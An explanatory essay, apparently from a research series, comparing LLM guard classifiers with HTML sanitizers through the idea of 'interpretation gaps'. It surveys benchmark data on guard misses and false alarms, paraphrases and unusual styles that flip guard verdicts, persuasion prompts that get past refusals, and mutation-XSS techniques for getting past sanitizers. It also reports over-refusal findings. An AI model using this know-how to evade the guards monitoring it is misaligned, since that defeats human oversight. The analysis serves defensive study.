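# Interpretation Gaps Between Guard Classifiers and the Models They Protect

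## Guard classifiers, target models and HTML sanitizers: the basics

A guard classifier, or guard, is a model that judges text going into or out of another model and can block it. The model it protects, called the target model or target, acts on the text, for example by answering a question or running a tool. Companies that build products on large language models use guards to stop abusive messages, requests for dangerous help and harmful answers. An interpretation gap exists when the guard and target interpret the same text so differently that the same policy gives different verdicts on the two interpretations. Web security has publicly documented cases, going back to at least 2000, of programs interpreting the same input differently. Some of these cases involve HTML sanitizers, which are programs that remove dangerous parts from HTML before a browser displays it.

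### One message through a deployment

When a user types a question into a company's support assistant, the application (the software around the assistant) first sends the message to an input guard. The guard returns a verdict. If it is "unsafe", the application sends the user a stock refusal, and the target never receives the message. If it is "safe", the application assembles the target's full prompt, which usually contains the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the task requires, followed by the new message. The target writes an answer, and an output guard checks it before the user gets it. If the output guard's verdict is "unsafe", the application withholds or replaces the answer.

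Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison run in partnership with NVIDIA, gives reasons for using both an input guard and an output guard. The input guard is meant to catch jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its rules), prompt injection (instructions planted in material the model will process) and attempts to extract personal data. Blocking these early also saves the cost of running the target. The output guard is meant to catch harmful answers to innocent-looking requests. Some products screen only inputs or only outputs, partly for speed. An input check can run alongside the target, while an output check may force the application to hold back a finished answer until the check is complete.

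A guard receives only what the application passes to it. Mozilla.ai maintains a common software interface to many guards. According to its page *Llama Guard*, Meta's guard of that name can take either a user's prompt alone or the prompt and the response together. When given both, it judges the response in light of the prompt. Guards usually return their verdicts as text, which the application must then interpret. If Mozilla.ai's software finds no readable verdict in the output of another guard, *WildGuard*, it treats the message as blocked.

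### How a language model takes in text

Computers represent text as characters, such as letters, digits and punctuation marks, each with its own number in the Unicode standard. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Models from different families generally have different tokenizers, so two models can receive the same sentence as different sequences of numbers.

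The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can process at once. Longer text has to be cut off or handled in pieces. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training; a "4B" model has about four billion of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes a text, so they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Most guards take text as input, but a probe is a small classifier that takes another model's activations.

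### Kinds of guard

The smallest guards are encoders, networks that process a whole text at once and output a score for each class without generating text. The operator picks a threshold, and the application blocks any text that scores above it. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, which comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, scores text for signs of an attack on the target model. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, covers it in the *BELLS-O* benchmark. Encoders take little compute to run, but they can detect some kinds of harmful content much better than others. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) found that EthicalEye, an encoder with 270 million parameters, caught 92% of profanity but 19% of violent content.

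Developers make a larger kind of guard by fine-tuning (further training) an ordinary language model on labelled examples of safe and unsafe text. The guard writes its verdict as a few words. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) documents one such guard, released in June 2026. It is a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 4B and accepts up to 128,000 tokens of context. It labels the user's message and any response separately as "safe" or "unsafe", and on request lists the categories violated, such as fraud or illegal activity.

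Guard classifiers differ in the verdicts they give. Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by codes from a list of 14 hazards. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives separate verdicts on whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. Alibaba's guard has a middle grade, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context, according to Mozilla.ai's page *Qwen3Guard*.

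An operator can also prompt a general model to act as judge instead of using a specialised one. Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B a short instruction to decide whether a safety filter should block the user's text, and included them in its comparison as an exploratory baseline. *BELLS-O* uses stronger general models as judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator can change such a judge's policy by rewriting the instruction.

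Fine-tuned guards and prompted judges overlap. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that the company trained further from gpt-oss to reason from any written policy the operator supplies and label content under it. The NVIDIA guard can also take a custom policy.

### Misses and false alarms

A guard can be wrong in two ways. A miss is harmful text that it lets through, and a false alarm is harmless text that it blocks. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful texts; the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless ones. Research papers often use other names. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark built around reasoning models, calls them the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Recall is the share of harmful text a guard catches, so it equals one minus the miss rate, and specificity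 is one minus the false-alarm rate. Precision is something else again: of everything the guard blocked, the share that really was harmful. The F1 score, a common headline figure, combines precision and recall as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and so gives no direct view of which error a guard tends to make.

For its accuracy test, Artificial Analysis ran every guard on the same 7,232 prompts. They came from WildGuardTest (a mix of synthetic and human-written examples), ToxicChat (real messages to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic) and XSTest (a hand-made set of 250 safe prompts containing alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts). The firm averaged F1 across the three sets with equal weight and reported recall and specificity separately. It found no single best guard. Some caught more harmful prompts but also blocked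 more harmless ones, and others did less of both. The test covered only prompts, not responses. NVIDIA's own guards were among those tested, though the firm says it carried out the analysis independently.

Two other 2026 tests report results for individual guards. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compares four guards with a group of general-purpose models on the same items. Harsh and colleagues ran 14 open guards on 79,331 English prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. The false-alarm rates in the table are calculated from the recall and precision they published.

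| Guard | Test | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Safety-Flag | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| WildGuard 7B | Harsh and colleagues | 26.2% | 33% |
| Aegis 7B | Safety-Flag | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Qwen Guard 4B | Harsh and colleagues | 16.0% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | Harsh and colleagues | 22.8% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Safety-Flag | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Harsh and colleagues | 66.7% | 11% |
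| ShieldGemma 9B | Safety-Flag | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Harsh and colleagues | 54.5% | 12% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Harsh and colleagues | 75.1% | 7% |
| General-purpose models, mean | Safety-Flag | 18.2% | 32.9% |

In both tests, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma rarely blocked harmless text but missed a lot of harmful text, while WildGuard missed less but blocked more harmless text. Harsh and colleagues found a negligible correlation between a guard's size and its recall. The largest of the 14 models they tested, at 20 billion parameters, had the second-lowest recall.

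The exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. WildGuard's miss rate more than doubles from one test to the other, probably largely because of the choice of test material. All the safe samples used by Harsh and colleagues, and nearly three quarters of the unsafe ones, came from a collection of web text that an automatic toxicity scorer had rated, with 0.5 as the cutoff between safe and unsafe. A guard whose policy allows swearing will score badly on such a set even if it reads every sample correctly. The paper's charts of right and wrong verdicts also imply higher false-alarm rates than its main results table for every guard except Qwen Guard (for ShieldGemma, about 26% instead of 12%).

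A guard classifier's false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which harmless prompts are used to test it. In Mozilla.ai's measurements, *WildGuard* wrongly blocked 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest but 78.9% of those in OR-Bench, another collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Qwen3Guard*'s rate rose from 12.8% to 81.4%, while *Llama Guard*'s rose only from 2.8% to 12.6%. In *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai treats two scores as comparable only if the dataset version, labelling, metric, threshold and test software all match.

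The threshold matters as much as the data. When Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdicts as safe, the guard missed 53% of unsafe prompts, and its false-alarm rate works out at about 7%. Counting those verdicts as unsafe cut the miss rate to 16% but raised the false-alarm rate to 46%. This moved the guard from tenth to first in a ranking by recall.

The practical effect of these rates depends on how common harmful messages are. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and 7% are harmful, as in ToxicChat. At the rates *Safety-Flag* gives for WildGuard, a guard would catch about 624 of the 700 harmful messages and miss 76. It would also block about 1,218 of the 9,300 harmless messages, so about two in three blocked messages would be harmless.

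### HTML, browsers and sanitizers

HTML is the text format of web pages. It mixes a page's words with tags that mark elements such as headings, links and images. A parser is a program that turns a string of characters into a structure a computer can act on. A browser's HTML parser turns the page into a tree of nested elements, such as a link inside a paragraph inside the body of the page. People write HTML carelessly, but the HTML standard specifies what tree a parser should build even from badly malformed input, so browsers repair missing or misplaced tags and display the page instead of an error message.

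A page can also contain scripts, small programs that the browser runs. A script has the powers of the site it came from, so it can read what the user sees there, send requests in the user's name and often access the data that keeps the user logged in. In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets their own script into a page that someone else will open, for example through a forum post or a profile description. The victim's browser cannot distinguish that script from the site's own and runs it with the same powers.

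A site could prevent this by displaying everything users submit as plain text. But webmail services and forums want to keep bold type, links and pictures, so they need a sanitizer. A typical sanitizer parses the submitted HTML into a tree, removes every element and attribute that is not on a list of permitted ones, and then serializes the tree (turns it back into a string). The site places that string in a page, and the visitor's browser parses it again. Mutation XSS is an attack in which HTML that was harmless as the sanitizer parsed it becomes active code when the browser parses it.

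### Parser differentials

A parser differential occurs when two parsers build different structures from the same input. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith start with a simple formal model in which parsers $P_1$ and $P_2$ both accept an input language $L$ but build different trees for some valid input $w$ in $L$. They then loosen the model because the input that causes trouble in practice is often invalid. In a 2022 case involving the video-calling program Zoom, the server's parser and the recipient's parser both accepted a malformed character but placed its end at different points, so the server handled one chat message and the recipient's program found two.

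Android had a differential between the parser that verified an app package and the parser that extracted its files. The verifier read a length field as a signed number and the extractor read it as unsigned, so they looked for the package's contents in different places. As a result, Android could approve one set of bytes and install another. In a 2003 Internet Explorer flaw, one part of the browser parsed a web address to display the site's name and another parsed it to fetch the page, so the browser could show the name of one site while loading a different one.

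Ali and Smith list several reasons parsers differ, including programming mistakes, disagreement over where a field ends, and different normalization (replacing variant forms with one standard form). Specifications can also be ambiguous, so two parsers can both follow the standard and still produce different results. Testing each program separately may not reveal the fault, because it lies in the combination. No general method can prove that two parsers agree, because a computer can decide the question for some classes of formal language but provably not for others. Sassaman and colleagues, whose work the survey builds on, therefore proposed keeping input formats simple enough to stay within the decidable classes. They also proposed a practical test in which two parsers receive the same input and their parse trees are compared.

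## What an interpretation gap is, and which guard errors are something else

A workable definition of an interpretation gap counts only the differences in how the guard and target process a message that change a verdict. Language models don't build parse trees that an engineer could compare, and any two of them process a sentence differently from tokenization onward. If every difference counted, every guard would have a gap with every target on every message.

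### The definition

A reading is what a system takes a text to say, given the context it receives. Let $x$ be the text, $c_G$ the context that the application gives the guard, and $c_T$ the context that it gives the target. The guard's reading is then $R_G(x, c_G)$ and the target's is $R_T(x, c_T)$. The operator's policy $V$ assigns each reading a verdict, "allow" or "block". An interpretation gap exists on $x$ when

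$$V(R_G(x, c_G)) \neq V(R_T(x, c_T)).$$

$V$ stands for the policy applied correctly, which may differ from what the guard outputs. The guard's and the model's readings can differ in detail without creating an interpretation gap. For example, if the guard mistakes the city in a request for restaurant tips, the policy still allows both readings.

An interpretation gap is dangerous when the guard misses a harmful meaning that the target picks up, for instance because the request is in a language that the guard handles poorly. A gap can also block harmless requests, when the guard flags a harmful meaning that the target would not act on. Suppose a user whose program has frozen asks a support assistant "How do I kill it?" The target has the earlier messages about the program, but a guard that receives only the last one might classify it as a question about killing an animal and leave the user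 without an answer.

A gap does not always cause an error. A guard may misinterpret a harmful request and still block it because it contains an alarming word. If neither the guard nor the target can interpret a harmful request, there is no gap, because the target cannot act on it.

### Errors with other causes

In a judgement error, the guard interprets the text as the target does but still gives the wrong verdict. For example, it might correctly interpret a message as a request for instructions on forging a prescription, but still output "safe".

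A badly set threshold can cause misses or false alarms even when the guard's scores are good. Qwen Guard's miss rate depended heavily on how Harsh and colleagues counted its middle grade, though the grades themselves did not change. Errors that persist at every threshold need another explanation. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three prompt-injection detectors and tested them on harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on its own held-out data blocked about a third of these prompts. Shire and Kim then tried the whole range of thresholds over repeated training runs, and none achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the outside prompts. The lowest average false-alarm rates were 23% to 28%, depending on the detector.

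That rules out the threshold as the only cause, but the detectors could have misread the prompts or misjudged them. Shire and Kim did not run a target model. They also chose the prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rates don't indicate how often false alarms occur in ordinary traffic. A single word can set off a false alarm. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that inserting one word common in attacks raised refusals by 40–50%, both in guards and in models fine-tuned to resist attacks, while comparable control words had no such effect.

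Guards and models can also produce conflicting verdicts because their policies differ. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) ran Wikipedia text on 421 topics through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a guard offered to developers, and asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to repeat it. The endpoint flagged 2.4% of the items, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, with limited overlap. Violence was the most common reason for the endpoint's flags. One flagged text described the car accident that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The endpoint may well have interpreted that passage correctly but applied a broader definition of forbidden violence than the other two models.

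Two systems given the same written rules may still apply them differently. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared models that applied the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. The rules cited by Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 correlated at 0.87 when the two models agreed on a label, but only at 0.48 when they disagreed. A fair test for a gap therefore needs one judge to apply $V$ to both readings.

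The target's own failure to refuse is also a separate matter. Developers train most targets to refuse harmful requests, but the training sometimes fails. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that a model's activations can represent a request as harmful even when the model complies, and as harmless even when it refuses. A target's compliance is therefore poor evidence that it failed to recognize the harm. The definition of an interpretation gap depends only on how the target reads the request, regardless of how it responds.

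### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 harmful requests arrive, and the target correctly interprets 900 of them. The guard correctly interprets 600 of those 900. It flags 95% of the requests it correctly interprets and 10% of the rest, perhaps because they contain a suspicious word.

| Requests the target understands | Number | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
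| The guard understands them too | 600 | 570 | 30 |
| The guard does not | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Total | 900 | 600 | 300 |

The guard misses 30 requests through bad judgement and 270 through the gap. With perfect judgement it would flag all 600 requests it understands, but 270 of the 300 misses would remain. If instead it understood all 900 and still flagged 95% of them, it would miss 45.

In general, let $u$ be the share of the target's understood requests that the guard also understands, $j$ the share of those that it flags, and $b$ the share of the others that it flags. Then

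$$\text{miss rate} = u(1-j) + (1-u)(1-b).$$

Here $u = 2/3$, $j = 0.95$ and $b = 0.10$, which gives a miss rate of one third. A guard that understood all 900 requests but flagged only 600 would have the same miss rate. It would need better training on the policy, while the guard in the example needs better comprehension. An operator who sees only verdicts cannot tell which kind of improvement a guard needs.

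### When a paraphrase changes the verdict

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether guards give the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing. They took prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write responses and then paraphrase them. The same model discarded paraphrases it judged to have changed the meaning. Six open guards scored each response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with 0.5 as the threshold. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase changed the verdict on the original response.

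| Guard | Original scored 0–0.25 | Original scored between 0.25 and 0.75 | Original scored 0.75–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

The left-hand column may be less alarming than it looks. It shows that a guard that was confident a response was unsafe often passed a reworded version. But round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses fell in that range, and a response counts even if the guard judges only one paraphrase differently.

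Some of the paraphrases probably did change the meaning. On a standard set of human-rated sentence pairs, Qwen's "same meaning" verdicts were right 64% of the time at the similarity level Pinneri and Louizos adopted. Accepting only its most confident verdicts raised that to 92% but discarded more than 90% of the true paraphrases. In one published pair, a stiff sentence about people having to return to their "national jurisdictions" becomes "They should go back to their own country." Llama Guard's score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, and many human moderators would also judge the second sentence more harshly.

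Other examples are harder to explain away. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41, so it classified the second polite refusal as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos also used refusals that people had written and checked by hand. Llama Guard 3 8B gave each of these an average score above 0.95, but after certain user prompts, its scores for the original refusal and a harmless change of subject differed by as much as 0.99.

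A guard built on a modern language model can almost certainly understand both of those refusals, and so can any target. If so, these are judgement errors, because the guard's reading stays the same while its verdict changes. The results of a repair by Pinneri and Louizos fit this explanation. They fine-tuned the guards to give all paraphrases of a response similar scores, without any new human labels. Verdict changes fell by about 58% on average, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark rose by about 2.5%.

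The case is less clear for unusual styles, such as mock Shakespeare and pirate talk. Before the extra training, rewording responses that a guard had confidently rated safe in one of these styles changed its verdict on 6% to 49% of them, depending on the guard, compared with less than 1% for ordinary paraphrases. The training made such changes more frequent in three of the six guards. A small guard might misread archaic English that a larger target understands, but the experiment had no target model, so we can't tell whether that happened.

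Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a score $p$ by a constant $T$ to make the guard less overconfident. For ShieldGemma, verdict changes in the middle range dropped from 50% to 3%. No verdict had changed, however. As their appendix proves, a positive $T$ leaves every score on its original side of 0.5:

$$p \geq 0.5 \iff \log\frac{p}{1-p} \geq 0 \iff \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{p}{1-p} \geq 0.$$

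The scaling had only moved responses from one confidence range to another.

### When a guard fails on new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. WildGuard fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell least, from 56.2% to 49.7%, but started far lower. Young suspects that some guards had seen the public prompts in training or had overfitted to their style, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove either.

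Part of the fall in accuracy comes from the mix of prompts. A guard should block 93% of the new prompts (135 of 145) but only about 62% of the public ones, so a permissive guard scores lower on the new set even if it catches harmful prompts at the same rate. The published totals give a rough estimate of that rate. Llama Guard 3 8B's overall accuracy dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught hardly changed, from about 21–22% of the public ones to between 19% and 27% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard's share fell sharply, from about 90% to between 29% and 36%. The new set is small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points, and all its prompts are in English.

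Poor generalization of this kind is compatible with an interpretation gap but does not demonstrate one. Many of the new prompts look harmless. In one, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks about the process for accessing a company's database. A target model would probably interpret that message as the guard does, as a routine business question. Whether to block it depends on the operator's policy towards people whose identity it cannot check. To demonstrate a gap, Young would have needed to show that a target recognised harm in prompts the guards passed, but the study did not run a target.

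Young found that Nemotron-Safety-8B responded to 13.6% of prompts as if it were a chat assistant, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did the same for 11.1%. Some of these responses contained the harmful material that the user had requested. A guard that writes a detailed, relevant answer has understood the request, so its error is that it performs the wrong task.

### How to observe a reading

Settling such cases takes evidence of a reading that is independent of the verdict. Otherwise anyone could call every wrong verdict a gap.

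The simplest way to check for a misreading is to ask each system to translate or restate the text. A wrong restatement is good evidence of a misreading, but a correct one is weaker evidence that the system read the text correctly. Many guards output only labels, so a researcher may have to question the general model the guard was built from, but fine-tuning may have changed how the guard reads. Asking for a restatement also directs attention to the meaning in a way that asking for a verdict may not.

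Models can describe something correctly and then fail to use what they described. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example of the concept, and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. These models are now old, and defining a concept differs from restating a message, so the exact rates may not carry over to current guards. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) found a similar pattern with derogatory speech. Models understood 97% of English items and 89% of Bangla ones, yet repeated the offensive terms about equally often in both languages.

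Comparing behaviour avoids the need to ask. If the target gives a relevant answer to a garbled question, it has understood at least the main point. Refusals are harder to interpret. In the first round of the test by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as its reason in 103 of 166 refusals, so those refusals were not evidence that it had seen harm. A guard's "safe" is equally ambiguous, since the guard may have understood the text and approved of it, or understood nothing.

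Zhao and colleagues also examined the model's activations. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. To test whether these patterns affected the model's judgement, the researchers altered the activations and asked the model whether the request could cause harm. Shifting a harmless request's activations in the "harmfulness" direction changed the answer from no to yes, while shifting them in the "refusal" direction generally did not.

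Zhao and colleagues then used the harmfulness signal as a detector. On requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. This resembles a dangerous gap, in which the target represents the harm internally but a separate guard misses it. But they did not measure how the guard interpreted the requests, so it may have understood them and misjudged them.

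A probe that separates harmful from harmless text may be tracking something other than harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that scored above 98% on familiar data but only 0% to 43% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of some prompts with harmless content and kept the sentence form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these versions as harmless, but accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers reworded them. The probes had largely learned how harmful requests are phrased. The intervention by Zhao and colleagues is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, because it changed the model's answer about harm.

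Newer tools describe activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions often contained false claims about the input, and accurate rebuilding does not guarantee that a description is true. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a follow-up on a smaller model, started the training from deliberately false descriptions and got almost the same rebuilding accuracy, though 99.3% of the resulting claims were implausible. A concept that the description leaves out may still be present in the activations, because the tool may be unable to put it into words, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out for a related method.

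According to the follow-up, claims about a text's general theme were plausible 64% of the time in the Anthropic team's own test, and claims about details were plausible 24% of the time. This seriously limits gap detection, because harmful and harmless requests on the same theme often differ in a detail.

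## Sanitizers that parsed HTML differently from the browser

Researchers can compare the trees that HTML parsers build, so documented cases of mutation XSS show in detail why a filter and the program behind it treat the same input differently. In the earliest cases, browsers rewrote a page's markup after a filter had approved it. In later cases, the sanitizer and the browser parsed the same markup differently.

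### How browsers rewrote approved markup

The security researcher Yosuke Hasegawa published the first known case in April 2007. Hasegawa explained in a 2010 talk, *Intenet Explorer exSpoilt Milk codes*, that the flaw was in how Internet Explorer handled innerHTML, a property that gives a page's scripts access to part of the page as a string. When a script reads the property, the browser serializes that part of the page's tree. When a script assigns a string to it, the browser parses the string and puts the result in the page. Scripts that copy content from one place to another often do both.

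Internet Explorer's serializer and parser followed different rules for quotation marks. HTML attributes, such as an image's description, usually have quotation marks around their values. The serializer omitted these if the value seemed simple enough not to need them, but the parser also accepted backticks as quotation marks, which the HTML specifications did not allow. A value containing backticks could therefore lose its real quotation marks when the browser serialized it, and the browser would then treat the backticks as quotation marks when it parsed the string again.

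Suppose an attacker sends an HTML email to a webmail user. The mail server's filter finds nothing to remove, because the suspicious characters are inside a quoted attribute value, where they are harmless. The browser parses and displays the message without running a script. When the user clicks "Reply", the page reads the message through innerHTML to quote it, and the browser serializes it without the quotation marks around that value. The page inserts this new string, which the filter never checked, into the editing box, and the browser parses it. This time the value ends early, and the rest of it becomes a separate attribute containing a script, which runs with the user's access to the mailbox.

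Hasegawa reported the flaw to Microsoft in November 2007. Microsoft kept the behaviour in Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 for backward compatibility, but the test version of Internet Explorer 9 no longer had it.

### Seven kinds of rewriting

The flaw looked like a single bug until Heiderich, Schwenk and colleagues (2013), in *mXSS attacks*, showed that it belonged to a larger class, which they named mutation-based XSS. Browsers did not serialize a page exactly as its developer had written it. Internet Explorer 8, for example, dropped empty attributes, put tag names in capitals and decoded character codes, all to save processing time. Most of these changes were harmless, but the paper describes seven kinds that were not:

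- backticks that replaced the real quotation marks, as in Hasegawa's case
- XML namespace labels that older browsers copied, without quotation marks, into the tags of elements they did not recognize
- escape codes in CSS (the language that controls a page's appearance) that became ordinary characters and ended a string early
- codes for a double quotation mark that became a single one, again ending a CSS string early
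- escape codes in the names of CSS properties that let text break out into the surrounding HTML tag
- character codes in style sheets that turned into live tags on pages delivered as XML
- the same decoding in SVG graphics embedded in ordinary HTML pages

In all seven, the browser removed or changed a quotation mark or code that had been keeping some text inactive.

Heiderich and colleagues found vulnerabilities in almost every webmail product they analysed, including Microsoft Hotmail, Yahoo! Mail and Roundcube. Webmail was especially exposed because replying, spell-checking and similar functions often re-read the message. The strings also got past server-side sanitizers such as HTML Purifier and AntiSamy, the XSS filters in browsers, web application firewalls and intrusion detection systems. The number of vulnerable websites is unknown, but about a third of the 10,000 most popular sites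 used innerHTML or similar code. Sites that use it only for their own trusted content are safe.

### Why filters could not simply block the strings

The strings contained no active code when a filter checked them. They used ordinary characters in permitted places, so a rule strict enough to catch them all would have broken many legitimate pages. To pick out only the dangerous ones, a filter would have had to simulate how Internet Explorer, Firefox and Chrome, the three major browser families of the time, rewrote them. One round of simulation would not always have been enough, because in six of the seven kinds, text with several layers of encoding could lose one layer each time the page re-read it.

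Sanitizer developers mostly added rules for the rewriting they already knew about. Marier (2011) wrote such a patch for HTML Purifier, with a comment explaining how Internet Explorer omitted quotation marks and then treated backticks as quotation marks. Two years later, Heiderich and colleagues still listed HTML Purifier among the filters with a backtick problem. They proposed, among other remedies, adding a space to the end of an attribute value, because Internet Explorer kept the quotation marks around any value containing a space. The space keeps the value safely quoted, so the filter doesn't have to recognize an attack.

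Another common way to make text safe is encoding, which replaces characters that have a function in HTML with codes. The browser displays an encoded angle bracket, for instance, but does not start a tag there. *www-project-java-encoder*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, explains why encoding the backtick did not prevent Hasegawa's flaw. The browser decoded the character during the first parse and did not encode it again when serializing, so the server's encoding was gone before the second parse. OWASP recommended that the page's own script encode the backtick again each time it read innerHTML. Developers could also stop copying content through innerHTML, or remove backticks from everything users submitted, although backticks have legitimate uses.

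Heiderich and colleagues also wrote TrueHTML, an 820-byte script that ran in the browser and made pages use the browser's XML serializer, which did not make the dangerous changes. On a random selection of 5,000 pages from popular sites, it increased loading time by a median of about 26%, though network delays made that figure unreliable. In a local test, an email took 349 milliseconds to load with the script and 316 without it.

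### How the term widened

Browser makers treated these cases as browser bugs and fixed them. But the term "mutation XSS" came to cover a second situation, as Klein and Johns (2024) explain in *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time*, in which the sanitizer does the first parse and the serialization, and the browser does only the second parse. Typically, the sanitizer parses the dangerous part as plain text and returns it unchanged, and the browser parses it as markup. The browser may be following the HTML Standard perfectly, with the fault entirely in the sanitizer's parser.

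Klein's talk about the study, *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, used HotCRP as an example. Many computer security conferences use this site to manage paper submissions. Klein set up a test conference there and found that a script in its description could get past the sanitizer. Because all conferences on the site share login data, an attacker could have stolen a visitor's password and seen everything the visitor had access to.

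The cause was a CDATA section, an XML notation for text that a parser should take literally. The sanitizer treated the whole section as inactive. HTML does not allow these sections in ordinary content, so browsers convert them into comments. The comment can end before the section does, and the browser then parses the rest of the section as part of the page. The PHP sanitizer from Typo3, a content management system, had the same fault.

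Copying the browser's parser into the sanitizer would remove many such disagreements but would not prevent all mutation. Some trees change when a program serializes them and parses the result, as van Kesteren (2021) noted, and the HTML Standard warns developers about this. A sanitizer can therefore parse its input exactly as a browser would, remove everything dangerous from the tree, and still return a string that the same parser would turn into a different tree.

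### Why it is hard to parse exactly as a browser does

A sanitizer needs to repair faulty HTML exactly as browsers do. For example, if a `<div>` appears directly inside a table, where HTML does not permit it, the browser moves it in front of the table. Some parsers cannot implement this rule properly because they output each element as they reach it, so they have already output the start of the table when they find the `<div>`. WHATWG's *Parsing HTML documents*, part of the HTML Standard, has a section on error handling and "strange cases", including wrongly nested tags and unexpected content in tables. Browser makers cannot easily drop these repairs because too many existing websites depend on them.

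The parsing rules also change inside SVG graphics and MathML formulas embedded in a page. In ordinary HTML, a browser parses everything inside an iframe element as text. Inside a formula, it treats iframe as an unknown MathML element and parses its contents as markup. Some HTML tags also end the embedded section, while other tags allow HTML within it. A sanitizer that misses one of these changes can apply the wrong rules to everything that follows.

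Some parsing rules depend on facts outside the HTML. The noscript element holds fallback content for browsers without JavaScript. The browser parses these contents as text if JavaScript is on and as markup if it is off. Almost all visitors have JavaScript on, and XSS cannot affect the others. Yet Klein and Johns found that only two of the 11 sanitizers they tested, both based on Google's abandoned Caja project, parsed noscript as if JavaScript were on. Many general HTML parsers assume that it is off, which is reasonable for collecting data from web pages but risky in a sanitizer.

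A sanitizer on a server also runs without information about which browser will receive its output or how the page will insert it. Browsers use one set of rules for whole documents and another for fragments that scripts add to a page. Firefox's fragment parser departed from the standard by staying in SVG mode after a tag that should have ended it. Klein and Johns found a fragment that was harmless in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, but ran a script in Firefox. A sanitizer that followed the standard exactly would have left its Firefox users vulnerable, while one that allowed for the Firefox fault would have damaged harmless content for users of other browsers.

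### Testing 11 sanitizers against three browsers

To find out how common these disagreements were, Klein and Johns built MutaGen, a program that generates HTML that is difficult to parse. They searched the HTML Standard and past bypasses for tags with complicated rules, and selected 47. MutaGen started from one of three simple fragments, each of which would run a harmless test script if a sanitizer failed to remove it. It then applied up to 25 random changes, such as enclosing the fragment in another element, placing it inside an attribute or encoding part of it. Klein and Johns generated 12 million different fragments this way.

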